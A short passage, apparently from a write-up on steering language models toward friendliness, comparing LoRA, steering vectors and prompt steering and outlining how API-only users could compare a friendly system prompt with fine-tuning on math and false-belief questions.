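| DiffMean | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With so few examples, LoRA was unreliable and the simple vector was weak. Prompt Steering needs no training examples, and A-PSR combines the same written instructions with the replies. With a few thousand good replies, LoRA becomes much more attractive.

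Companies that rent a model through an online service usually have no access to its activations or weights, so they can't steer it or train their own adapter. They can write a system prompt or, if the provider offers it, pay for fine-tuning, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with GPT-4o. To apply the same protocol, a company can write several system prompts that ask for increasing friendliness, find the one that makes the model as friendly as the fine-tuned version, and compare the two on math and on questions that include a false belief.
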